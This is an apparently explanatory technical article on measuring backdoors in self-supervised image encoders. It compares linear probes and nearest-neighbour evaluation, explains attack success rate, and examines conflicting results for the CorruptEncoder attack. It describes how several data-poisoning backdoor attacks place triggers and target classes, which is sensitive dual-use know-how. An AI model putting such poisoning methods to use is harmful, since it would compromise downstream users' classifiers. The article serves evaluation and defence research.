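# Measuring backdoors in self-supervised encoders: linear probes, nearest-neighbour accuracy and attack success rate

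## Why a backdoored encoder needs a classifier before it can be tested

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what the image contains. In ResNet-50, a common network design, the list has 2,048 entries. Self-supervised pre-training produces such an encoder from images without class labels. Users can then attach their own classifiers, such as one for traffic signs or one for animals, and train them with few labelled images because the encoder already extracts useful features. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the encoder may therefore reach many classifiers at once. To measure how well the attack works, or how well a defence has removed the backdoor, an evaluator also has to attach a classifier, and the choice of classifier affects the result.

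### Self-supervised pre-training

Most of the pre-training methods that backdoor studies examine make two altered copies of each image, called views, for example by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. They then train the encoder to output similar vectors for the two views. If this were the only requirement, an encoder could meet it perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image, which would make it useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid it.

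Contrastive methods avoid it by also requiring that views of different images yield dissimilar vectors. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which takes these contrasting examples, or negatives, from the current batch of images. A batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 negatives for each pair of views of the same image. MoCo v2, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2020), keeps a queue of negatives instead, so it doesn't need very large batches.

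BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) proposed BYOL in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. It trains a network to predict, from one view, the output that a slowly moving average of its own past weights gives for the other view. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that the moving average was unnecessary. SimSiam runs the same network on both views and blocks the training signal on one side. With the block, a linear classifier on its features reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Without the block, the encoder collapsed and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance.

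After training, SimCLR and BYOL discard the auxiliary layers and keep only the encoder. The encoder has no outputs for classes such as "truck" or "stop sign".

### How a backdoor enters an encoder

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, a pattern such as a small patch or a faint frequency change that the attacker adds to an image. A backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary images, but on triggered images it gives the result the attacker chose. An attacker can put a backdoor into an encoder in two ways. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) studies an attack in which the attacker slips triggered images into the unlabelled pre-training data, and the victim's own training installs the backdoor. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attack in which the attacker alters the weights of a clean, already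 trained encoder and passes it on to users.

Recent papers make the same division. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) sorts earlier attacks into those that poison pre-training data and those that modify the encoder's parameters, and *DEFUSE* (2026) separates data poisoning from direct manipulation of training. The type of attack also affects whether an evaluator already has a clean encoder for comparison. Jia and colleagues started from a clean encoder and could compare the altered encoder with it, while Saha and colleagues had to pre-train a second encoder on unpoisoned images.

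### What the vectors show without a classifier

A backdoor in an ordinary classifier works if the classifier assigns images with the trigger to the target class, the class that the attacker wants. An encoder doesn't assign classes, so it can't misclassify an image. In their review of the field, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) locate encoder backdoors in the geometry of the vectors the encoder produces rather than in the boundaries between classes.

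Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured this geometry in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They took 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed the average cosine similarity between the images' vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Adding the trigger raised the average from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored one. The trigger had sent nearly every image to the same small region of the feature space, and detecting this required no labels. Feng and colleagues built a detector, DECREE, on this observation.

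It is therefore possible to find evidence of a backdoor in an encoder alone, but the similarity of 0.99 does not show where the region lies. It could lie among the vectors of trucks or of some other class, or in a part of the space that no class occupies, and the consequences for a user would differ in each case. Determining its location relative to the classes requires dividing the space into classes.

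### The full model and its two scores

The full model is a composition of two functions:

h(x) = g(f(x))

Here x is an image, f is the encoder, which turns x into a feature vector, and g is the attached classifier, which turns the vector into a class label. (Chen and colleagues use g for something else, one of the auxiliary layers that SimCLR discards.) The classifier may be linear, a small neural network or a vote among labelled examples. Jia and colleagues also describe a zero-shot classifier for encoders that learn from images paired with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. It compares an image's vector with the vectors of short sentences that each name one class. This method needs no labelled images, but it still includes a classifier g, for which somebody has to write the list of classes.

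In a constructed example, changing the classifier g takes the attack success rate from 100% to 0% while the encoder f stays the same. Suppose f sends every triggered image to the two-number vector (0.8, 0.6). A linear classifier scores each class by multiplying the vector with that class's weights and adding up. With weights (1, 0) for "truck" and (0, 1) for "bird", truck scores 0.8 and bird 0.6. If truck is the target class, the attack succeeds every time. A second classifier, fitted to other labelled images, has the same weights for truck but (0.6, 0.9) for bird. Bird now scores 1.02 and truck still scores 0.8, so the attack fails every time.

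Real results also depend on the classifier g, most clearly when g has no class for the target. Feng and colleagues tested an encoder whose backdoor steered triggered images towards a digit "one" from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With a classifier for SVHN attached, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images. With classifiers for STL-10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (traffic signs), they could not report a success rate because neither dataset contains the target. Neural Cleanse and ABS, two existing scanners that look for backdoors in classifiers, flagged the SVHN classifier and passed the other two, although all three used the same backdoored encoder. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) addresses the missing class by adding truck images to two labelled datasets that had none, so that a linear classifier can answer "truck".

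The source of the labelled images also affects the results. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports a test on ImageNet-100-O, a subset of ImageNet that does not overlap with the one used for pre-training. Both attack success and ordinary accuracy fell. A success rate therefore always depends on both the encoder f and the classifier g, and a paper that reports one for "the encoder" leaves out part of the set-up.

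Studies usually report two quantities for this pair. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that h labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from non-target classes that h labels as the target. These measures correspond to the two goals that Jia and colleagues ascribe to an attacker, who wants triggered images to be labelled as the target class and everything else to look normal.

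Saha and colleagues give an example of why clean accuracy cannot replace a measurement of the attack. They chose the dog breed Rottweiler as the target, poisoned 0.5% of the pre-training images and trained linear classifiers on the finished encoders. With MoCo v2, clean accuracy was 49.9% on both the clean and the backdoored encoder. With BYOL, it was 60.0% on the clean encoder and 62.5% on the backdoored one. The difference appeared when they pasted the trigger onto the validation images and counted how many the classifier wrongly labelled Rottweiler. The count rose from 25 on the clean encoder to 458 on the backdoored one with MoCo v2, and from 32 to 966 with BYOL. These are counts of false positives, which must be converted to rates before they can be compared with an attack success rate from another paper.

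### Where the two protocols come from

A linear probe is a linear classifier that an evaluator trains on labelled feature vectors while the encoder's weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a probe to each of many layers in networks that already classified images, and they compared the probes to thermometers, which take a reading without altering what they measure. In a ResNet-50, the probe's error on ImageNet fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) describes an early use on self-supervised features, in which the researchers froze a network pre-trained to colour grey photographs and then fitted linear classifiers to its layers. The method is appealing because a linear classifier can do little by itself, so a high score has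 to come mostly from the features. By 2020, Chen and colleagues called the protocol widely used and treated its test accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the features.

Nearest-neighbour classification, or kNN, does not require training a classifier. The evaluator stores the vectors of a set of labelled images, finds the k stored vectors most similar to that of a new image, and takes a vote among their labels. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) argued for kNN as a test of unsupervised features. They saw no clear reason why features learned on one task should make the classes of another, unknown task linearly separable. Their own method trained a network to tell each image from every other by the similarity of their vectors, which kNN tests directly. On CIFAR-10, the features scored 80.8% with kNN and 75.4% with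 a linear classifier. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, they scored 46.5% with kNN and 54.0% with a linear classifier, which in this case used an earlier and larger layer.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues added the vote for a more practical reason in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced the pre-training method DINO. Linear probing and fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder's own weights, are both sensitive to settings, and changing the learning rate alone produced large differences in accuracy. The vote needed only a value for k and a single pass over the labelled data. Twenty neighbours worked best in most of their runs, whereas Wu and colleagues had used 200.

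Caron and colleagues also report both scores for published encoders, and the two scores sometimes rank the encoders differently. Among the ResNet-50 encoders, BYOL beat Barlow Twins by 74.4% to 73.2% with a linear classifier but lost by 64.8% to 66.0% under the nearest-neighbour vote. This comparison involved no attack, so the choice of g can reverse a ranking of encoders even on clean images. That is a reason for caution when a ranking of attacks or defences rests on one protocol. Researchers who study pre-training still report both scores. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (September 2026) uses a linear probe and a vote of ten neighbours on frozen features, and describes this as standard practice.

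### Why backdoor research adopted them

Part of the explanation is that labels are easy to get for benchmark data. ImageNet already has them, so an evaluator can use them even though self-supervised pre-training ignores them. Saha and colleagues pre-trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet without labels, then fitted linear classifiers to a labelled 1% or 10% of the same subset, excluding poisoned images. Somebody who has pre-trained on a billion photographs from the web has no such labels and must collect some or borrow another dataset.

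A better argument for the linear probe is that it resembles how a customer would use the encoder. Jia and colleagues assume a customer who obtains an encoder from an untrusted source and trains a classifier on a labelled dataset that the attacker cannot see or alter. An evaluator who freezes the encoder and trains a probe on clean labelled images does much the same thing, so the resulting ASR estimates what that customer would face. The estimate is less reliable for a customer who fine-tunes, because fine-tuning changes f as well as g.

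A nearest-neighbour vote resembles fewer uses of an encoder than a linear probe does, the closest being similarity search, and its main advantage is that it takes less work. Chen and He used kNN accuracy to monitor SimSiam during pre-training, and a backdoor can need the same kind of monitoring. The 2025 paper *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* tracks an earlier attack, CorruptEncoder, over the course of pre-training and reports an ASR of 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs, often followed by a decline. Each point on such a curve needs a classifier fitted to the encoder at that point in training. A probe must be trained again each time, with its own learning rate and schedule, whereas a vote only requires the evaluator to recompute the stored vectors and count the neighbours again.

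## Choosing the downstream task and the target class

An evaluator needs labelled images for the attached classifier. These can come from the pre-training dataset, with its labels restored, or from a separate dataset with its own classes. The evaluator must also check whether the chosen dataset includes the target class. The source of the images and the presence of the target class determine whose risk the attack success rate (ASR) describes. They are also relevant to a disagreement between two papers about whether an attack called CorruptEncoder works at all.

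### Same-data and transfer tests

In a same-data test, the classifier learns classes whose images the encoder has already seen without labels. The test represents an organisation that collects a large set of images, pre-trains on all of them and labels a small part for its own use. An attacker who poisons such a collection can choose a target class that occurs in it. In SSL-Backdoor, the attack of Saha and colleagues, the attacker pastes a patch onto images of the target class, and the encoder learns to associate the patch with that class during pre-training. CTRL also poisons images of the target class, but its trigger is a faint change to the image's frequencies, which covers the whole image and so survives random cropping.

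In a transfer test, the classifier trains on a different dataset. This represents a user who downloads a finished encoder for their own task, and the attacker's knowledge matters here. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposed CorruptEncoder for an attacker who selects a downstream task in advance, picks one of its classes and obtains a few images of that class. The attacker cuts out the object and pastes it, together with the trigger, into unrelated background pictures. If random cropping then produces one view with the object and another with the trigger, pre-training makes the two views' vectors similar.

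A high ASR on the selected task is weaker evidence about other users than about those the attacker had in mind. Zhang and colleagues tested three downstream tasks that all contained the target class, a hunting dog, and measured ASRs of 89.9%, 92.7% and 90.4%. The attack therefore extends to other tasks with the same class, but these figures don't show how it affects a user whose task has no hunting dogs.

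### Tasks that lack the target class

A classifier without the target class has no ASR, as in the tests by Feng and colleagues. Li, Pang and colleagues faced the same problem in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the 2023 paper that introduced CTRL, when they moved encoders between datasets. They pre-trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and trained the classifier on the other one or on the traffic signs of GTSRB. Because the classes differed, they did not use a target class and instead measured how much the trigger lowered ordinary accuracy. When they pre-trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, the model labelled 55.7% of clean images correctly and 20.5% of triggered ones.

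Later that year, several of the same researchers published a fuller set of transfer results in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023). They tested both directions with three self-supervised methods and with a model pre-trained on labels. The last column below is the clean accuracy minus the drop.

| Pre-training data | Classifier's data | Method | Accuracy on clean images | Drop with trigger (points) | Accuracy on triggered images |
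|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 15.1% | 7.9 | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 30.1% | 26.2 | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 32.1% | 23.4 | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 28.3% | 23.6 | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 46.7% | 32.4 | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 53.3% | 35.2 | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 60.7% | 44.3 | 16.4% |
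| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 55.7% | 41.4 | 14.3% |

The trigger clearly harms users whose classes differ from those of the pre-training data, but it is less clear what kind of harm the drop in accuracy represents. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60% of 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten classes. If one trigger makes the classifier answer "ship" every time, accuracy falls to 10%, because 100 of the images are ships. If another trigger makes it answer at random, accuracy also falls to about 10%. The drop is about 50 points in both cases, but only the "ship" trigger lets an attacker predict the answer.

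The share of triggered images that receive the most common wrong label would distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues do not tabulate this share in the CTRL paper, but they observe that most triggered images ended up in a single wrong class. When the target class was "truck" in the pre-training data and the new task had no such class, triggered images tended to be classified as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". These observations suggest that the trigger still moves images to a particular place in the feature space, and that the new classifier assigns them the nearest class. An attacker who knew the user's classes might guess the resulting label, but could not choose it freely.

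The transfer table also has no row for an encoder without a backdoor. A trigger that changes an image's frequencies may lower accuracy on any encoder, so part of each drop could be unrelated to the poisoning.

An ASR measured on the pre-training dataset is a poor guide to how much accuracy the attack removes on another dataset. Li and colleagues pre-trained encoders on CIFAR-100 and, with a CIFAR-100 classifier, measured ASRs of 98.1% for SimCLR, 88.8% for MoCo and 82.5% for BYOL. When they moved to CIFAR-10, SimCLR lost the least accuracy and BYOL the most. BYOL's higher clean accuracy partly explains this, but SimCLR also lost the smallest share of its clean accuracy, at 66% against 73% for BYOL and 74% for MoCo.

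An evaluator who needs an ASR can instead put the missing class back, as the weight-symmetry paper did with trucks. The result then applies to a user whose task includes that class, and the user in question may not have such a task.

### Conflicting results for CorruptEncoder

Zhang and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-18 encoders with MoCo v2 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They added 650 poisoned images, 0.5% of the total, made from only three images of the target class. They then trained linear classifiers on four downstream tasks and averaged each attack success rate (ASR) over three trials. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, reached an ASR of 96.2% on the pre-training classes, 89.9% on another 100 ImageNet classes, 72.1% on a dataset of pet breeds and 89% on a dataset of flowers. The same triggers reached 1.5% or less on an encoder without a backdoor.

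They also ran three earlier attacks. PoisonedEncoder joins an image the attacker wants misclassified and an image of the target class into one picture, so that random crops of the two are paired. It reached 76.7% on the pre-training classes and between 44.4% and 53.2% on the other three tasks. CTRL reached between 18% and 35.4% across the four tasks, and SSL-Backdoor between 1% and 14.3%.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (May 2026) compared six poisoning attacks in a single framework in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. They tested whether a dataset's owner could use such attacks as a watermark, to prove later that somebody had trained on the data. They pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with "truck" as the target class and poisoned 1% of the images. The attack success rates of CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder stayed at about 10%, which is chance level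 for ten classes, with all four pre-training methods.

The table sets the same-data results of the two papers side by side. Both used ResNet-18.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 100 ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 |
| Target class | Greater Swiss Mountain dog | Truck |
| Poisoned images | 0.5% | 1% |
| Pre-training | MoCo v2, 200 epochs | SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, 600 epochs |
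| Classifier | Linear | Not named |
| ASR of CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | About 10% |
| ASR of PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | About 10% |
| ASR of CTRL | 28.8% | SimCLR 97.9%, SimSiam 93.2%, BYOL about 66%, MoCo v2 about 10% |
| ASR of SSL-Backdoor | 5.5% | From about 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) |

The two strongest attacks in the earlier paper both failed in the 2026 comparison, where two newer attacks did well. BLTO, which optimises its trigger against a simulated pre-training run, reached between 90.8% and 92.8%. Noisy Alignment, which combines a triggered image and a target-class image in one picture, exceeded 88% with every method.

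Dai and colleagues then moved to 100 ImageNet classes, where SSL-Backdoor and CTRL fell to roughly chance. BLTO lost about ten points, and Noisy Alignment stayed close to 100% with three methods and at around 85% with MoCo v2. They left CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder out of this round because of the CIFAR-10 results, so they never tested CorruptEncoder on the kind of data on which Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.2%.

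### The classifier behind the 2026 figures

Dai and colleagues say their ASRs measure the encoder rather than a downstream classifier. Some classifier must have produced the figures, but they do not name one in their set-up. They mention linear classifiers only when describing how the original attacks worked.

The paper gives separate accuracies for the encoder and for a downstream model fine-tuned on a labelled fifth of the training data. For unpoisoned CIFAR-10 the two differ by less than 1.4 points. For ImageNet the encoder figure is between 3.8 and 5.4 points lower, for example 45.5% against 49.3% with SimCLR. The paper also tracks accuracy and ASR during pre-training. A nearest-neighbour vote would fit these details, but so would a linear classifier retrained at intervals, so how the encoder accuracy was measured remains a guess.

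Other figures in the same paper suggest that the encoder-level ASR may not carry over to a downstream classifier. To detect their watermark, Dai and colleagues measured how similar a model's outputs on triggered images are to each other, then subtracted the same measure for clean images. When the outputs are class labels, a matching pair counts as 1 and a differing pair as 0. If nearly every triggered image is labelled "truck" and the clean images are spread evenly over the nine other classes, the difference should be close to 0.9. For Noisy Alignment, it was 0.24 with SimCLR, where the encoder-level ASR was nearly 100%, and −0.21 with MoCo v2. Either the fine-tuned classifier assigned far fewer triggered images to a single class than the encoder-level ASR implies, or the clean test images were much less varied than the method requires. The negative value suggests the second explanation,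 because an evenly spread set of clean images could not produce it.

They used the same measure, which reflects similarity rather than attack success rate, in their transfer test. They fine-tuned encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 for two other datasets, STL-10 and ImageNette. With SimCLR, and with class probabilities as the output, CTRL's difference fell from 0.31 on the original data to 0.10 and 0.12 after transfer. BLTO's rose from 0.17 to 0.30 and 0.33, overtaking CTRL's.

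### What could explain the conflict

Some possible explanations for the different results can be ruled out or are unlikely. Both papers used ResNet-18 and included MoCo v2. Dai and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the data, which should have helped the attack, since Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's ASR rises with the poisoning rate and then levels off. Longer training also seems an unlikely explanation. The Noisy Alignment paper reports that CorruptEncoder often declines after an early peak, but the 2026 results show no such peak, and Dai and colleagues describe an ASR that stayed around 10%.

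They attribute the failures to the target class, arguing that both attacks need one that is absent from the pre-training data, so that the encoder can tie the trigger to it alone. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of clean trucks, which would disturb the association. The earlier results contradict this as a general rule. CorruptEncoder reached its highest ASR of the four tasks, 96.2%, when the pre-training and downstream classes were the same, and PoisonedEncoder also did best in that test.

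A weaker version of the argument could still hold. If the classes are about equally large, the target class made up 10% of the data in CIFAR-10 and 1% in the ImageNet subset. The 2026 experiment, on CIFAR-10, then had one poisoned image for every ten clean images of the target class, and the earlier one, on the ImageNet subset, had one for every two. The clean images may have outweighed the poisoned ones only in CIFAR-10. Neither paper varied this ratio, but an evaluator could do so by removing most of the truck images before pre-training.

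In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and 1% poisoning, and trained a small two-layer network as the classifier. PoisonedEncoder's ASR was between 10.7% and 11.1%, nearly the same as in 2026, so the unnamed classifier is not needed to explain its failure. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL also ranked in the same order as in 2026, with ASRs of 33.2% and 85.3% using SimCLR.

The dataset does not fully explain the PoisonedEncoder results either. Li and colleagues measured ASRs of 1.0% to 1.4% on 100 ImageNet classes, scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.7%. A likely reason is that the two groups tested different versions of the attack. PoisonedEncoder was designed to make a classifier misclassify particular images, and Li and colleagues attribute its low ASR to this design, which does not generalise to every image with a trigger. Zhang and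 colleagues gave it the same patch trigger as their own attack. The name "PoisonedEncoder" in a results table therefore does not identify which version was tested.

These papers include no comparable third experiment for CorruptEncoder. The dataset, image size, target class and its share of the data, implementation details and possibly the classifier all changed at once. The 2026 set-up also omits the trigger size and the number of reference images for the CorruptEncoder run, although both affected the ASR in the original experiments. The effect of the classifier cannot be separated from the others on this evidence. To isolate it, an evaluator would have to take one CorruptEncoder encoder from each dataset and score each encoder with both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour vote. If the two scores agreed on each encoder, the classifier would not be the cause.

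Until somebody does this, the 2026 result supports only the claim that CorruptEncoder failed with the CIFAR-10 class "truck" as its target under one implementation. It does not refute the earlier success on ImageNet classes.

### The effect of the target class

Testing a single target class can be misleading, even with everything else fixed. Zhang and colleagues repeated their transfer test with four target classes from the same downstream dataset. CorruptEncoder's attack success rate ranged from 84.3% for "ski mask" to 99.4% for "komondor", a dog breed. PoisonedEncoder's ranged from 7.3% for "Rottweiler" to 61% for "komondor". If they had tested only Rottweiler, PoisonedEncoder would have looked like a failure, slightly worse than SSL-Backdoor at 8%. With komondor, it led SSL-Backdoor by more than 40 points.

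CorruptEncoder was less sensitive to the pre-training data in the original experiments. With MoCo v2 and the same downstream task, Zhang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 96.9% after pre-training on a different set of 100 ImageNet classes, 93.4% with the MSCOCO photographs and 93.2% with the SUN397 scene collection. These results show that the original success did not depend on one particular set of pre-training images, but they don't explain the 2026 result, because none of these datasets resembles CIFAR-10 in image size or number of classes.

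### Matching the test to the claim

Testing a claim about an encoder requires different labelled images from testing a claim about a user's task. The table lists the main claims and the test that could support each one. In every case, the evaluator also needs the result for the same trigger on a clean encoder.

| Claim | Test that could support it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "This encoder is backdoored towards class t" | Same-data test with a named classifier, if t occurs in the pre-training data; otherwise a labelled dataset that contains t | Whether a user with other classes is at risk |
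| "This encoder reacts abnormally to the trigger" | Similarity among the vectors of triggered images, without labels | Which class, if any, the images would receive |
| "This user's task is compromised, and the attacker can choose the label" | ASR on the user's own task and type of classifier, with the target class among its labels | Other tasks and other target classes |
| "The trigger damages this user's task, which lacks the target class" | Drop in accuracy, together with the share of triggered images that receive the most common wrong label | Whether the attacker could have predicted that label |
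| "The attack reaches any task that contains class t" | ASR on several downstream datasets with that class, as in the hunting-dog test of Zhang and colleagues | Tasks without the class |
| "This published attack does not work" | Reproduction of the original result, followed by changes to one condition at a time | Conditions that nobody has varied |

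## Training and reading a linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest classifier an evaluator can train on a set of labelled images that includes the target class. Training it takes little time compared with pre-training, which took Saha and colleagues about 12 hours per encoder on two or four graphics cards. In some of the experiments below, changing either the number of labels or whether the encoder was frozen shifted the ASR by about 50 percentage points or more.

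### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder f. Its weights must stay fixed, and its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, must use the averages stored during pre-training. Otherwise an image's features depend on the other images in its batch, and a batch full of triggered images would shift them all.
2. Run each labelled image through f and store its feature vector. For a ResNet-18 this usually means the 512 numbers after the last pooling layer.
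3. Normalise each vector by dividing it by its length.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the vectors and their labels.
5. Add the trigger to a copy of every test image, then classify the originals for the clean accuracy and the copies from non-target classes for the ASR.

For step 4, let xᵢ be one of n labelled images, yᵢ its label out of K classes, and zᵢ = f(xᵢ)/‖f(xᵢ)‖ its normalised vector. The probe has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k. It computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

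sₖ(z) = wₖ · z + bₖ

pₖ(z) = exp(sₖ(z)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(z))

Training looks for the weights and constants that minimise

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_yᵢ(zᵢ) + (λ/2) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives each image's correct label a high probability. The second, called weight decay, penalizes large weights. Saha and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for most of their probes. If all weights start at zero, every class initially has probability 1/K and the loss is ln K, which is about 4.6 for 100 classes and 2.3 for ten.

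The minimisation changes only w and b. If none of the labelled images contains the trigger, the probe cannot learn to associate the trigger with a class, so the model's response to it must come from the features that f produces.

Normalisation makes a given learning rate behave similarly on different encoders. Without it, a rate that suits one encoder may be far too small or too large for another. Suppose the probe takes one training step on a single image, with learning rate η. The step changes the weight vector of the correct class by η(1 − p)z, where p is the probability the probe gave that class. This raises the image's score for the class by η(1 − p)‖z‖², ignoring the constant b and weight decay. With η = 0.01 and p close to 0, the score rises by about 0.01 if z has length 1 and by about 1 if z has length 10.

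*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* applies this normalisation to stabilise training but does not compare results with and without it. It also trains its probes on randomly cropped and flipped images. An evaluator who does the same has to recompute the vectors on each pass through the data instead of storing them once in step 2.

### Keeping poisoned images out of the labelled set

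In the attack of Saha and colleagues, half of the roughly 1,300 images of the target class carry the trigger. If an evaluator restores the labels and draws 1% of each class at random for the probe, about six or seven of the 13 target-class images will carry the trigger, and none of the roughly 1,290 images from other classes will. The trigger then predicts the target class perfectly within this labelled set. If any feature responds to the trigger, as may happen even in a clean encoder, the probe can lower its loss by giving that feature a high weight for the target class.

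If the probe is trained on poisoned images, the result would describe supervised poisoning, in which a classifier learns the trigger from labelled examples. This can work well without any self-supervised backdoor. Noisy Alignment reports ASRs of 24.8% on ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 80.9% on CIFAR-10 for ordinary supervised classifiers trained on Saha and colleagues' poisoned images. Training adjusted every layer of these classifiers, so a probe might learn the trigger less well, but the figures give an idea of how large the error could be.

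There are two ways to keep the labelled set clean. Saha and colleagues left out the poisoned images when they drew labelled images from the pre-training dataset. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, split the training set nine to one before pre-training. They discarded the labels of the larger part, poisoned some of its images and pre-trained on it. They used the smaller part only to train the linear classifier.

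The nine-to-one split is easier to check, because no image appears in both parts. It also resembles the case of a customer whose images were never in the pre-training data. However, it takes a tenth of the images away from pre-training, which leaves 5,000 labelled images for the probe on CIFAR-10 and about 13,000 on ImageNet-100.

### The design of Saha and colleagues

Later studies reuse much of the experiment that Saha and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022. The Noisy Alignment paper, for example, uses their triggers, their version of ImageNet-100 and their poisoning rate of 0.5%. Saha and colleagues paired ten randomly chosen target classes with ten triggers, each a random 4 × 4 grid of coloured squares enlarged to 50 × 50 pixels. For each pair, they poisoned about 650 images by placing the trigger at random positions.

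They did this with several self-supervised methods, including MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF. MSF extends BYOL by also pulling an image's vector towards those of its nearest neighbours. They also used two older methods, Jigsaw, which trains a network to put the pieces of an image in order, and RotNet, which trains one to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

The team counted false positives on the validation images with and without the trigger. Dividing the count on triggered images by the 4,950 validation images outside the target class gives an attack success rate.

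False positives on clean images are also useful, because they show when the probe chooses a class too often even without a trigger. On the clean BYOL encoder, a probe trained with 1% of the labels wrongly labelled 109 clean images "vacuum cleaner", and one trained with 10% did so 50 times.

The team also varied the amount of poison for MoCo v2, using 1% of the labels. At a poisoning rate of 1%, which they later used to test a distillation defence, the mean number of false positives rose to 1,683. At 0.05%, it was almost the same as on the clean encoder. This is a useful check on the probe, because a measure of the backdoor should change with the amount of poison.

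### The effect of the number of labels

Saha and colleagues trained their probes on 1% of the labelled images and again on 10%, without changing how they trained the encoders. The table's figures for the backdoored encoders are averages over the ten pairs of target class and trigger.

| Pre-training method | Clean accuracy, 1% of labels | Clean accuracy, 10% of labels | False positives with trigger, 1% of labels | False positives with trigger, 10% of labels |
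|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 61.6% | 461 | 606 |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 72.7% | 1,442 | 1,872 |
| MSF | 60.1% | 68.4% | 830 | 1,491 |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 35.1% | 58 | 46 |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 40.6% | 63 | 32 |

The count rose by about 30% for MoCo v2 and BYOL and by 80% for MSF, but stayed low for Jigsaw and RotNet. Papers should therefore report the number of labelled images alongside the ASR, or readers could mistake a better-trained probe for a stronger attack.

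Although the average count rose with more labels, the count for individual combinations of target class and method rose in only 23 of 30 cases across MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, and fell in the other seven. For BYOL with "ambulance" as the target, it dropped from 916 to 429. More labels do not add a fixed percentage to the ASR, so an evaluator cannot correct a result from 1% of the labels by multiplying it by a constant.

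In one case, whether the attack appeared to work depended on how many labels were used to train the probe. With MSF and "Rottweiler" as the target class, probes trained on 1% of the labels assigned 14 triggered images to that class on the backdoored encoder and 15 on the clean one, so the attack appeared to have failed completely. With 10% of the labels, the counts were 382 and 21.

The results from the smaller set of labels already showed that the trigger affected the backdoored encoder, although it did not produce the label "Rottweiler". Accuracy on triggered images was 38.8% with the backdoored encoder and 53.9% with the clean one, a difference of about 750 images out of 5,000.

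Saha and colleagues do not list which wrong labels these images received, but when they pre-trained MoCo v2 on the full ImageNet with the same target class, the five classes that received the most triggered images were all dog breeds, including Rottweiler. In the MSF experiment, the encoder may also have placed the triggered images near the dogs, where a probe trained on 13 images per class separated the breeds poorly. A ResNet-18 probe for 100 classes has 51,200 weights, and many different sets of weights can fit 1,300 labelled images.

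The round with more labels probably also involved more updates to the weights. The paper's supplement gives one training schedule per method, measured in epochs, or passes through the labelled data. If the schedule and batch size stayed the same, ten times as many images meant ten times as many updates. Some of the increase in false positives could therefore come from the longer training. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could train on 1% of the labels for ten times as many epochs.

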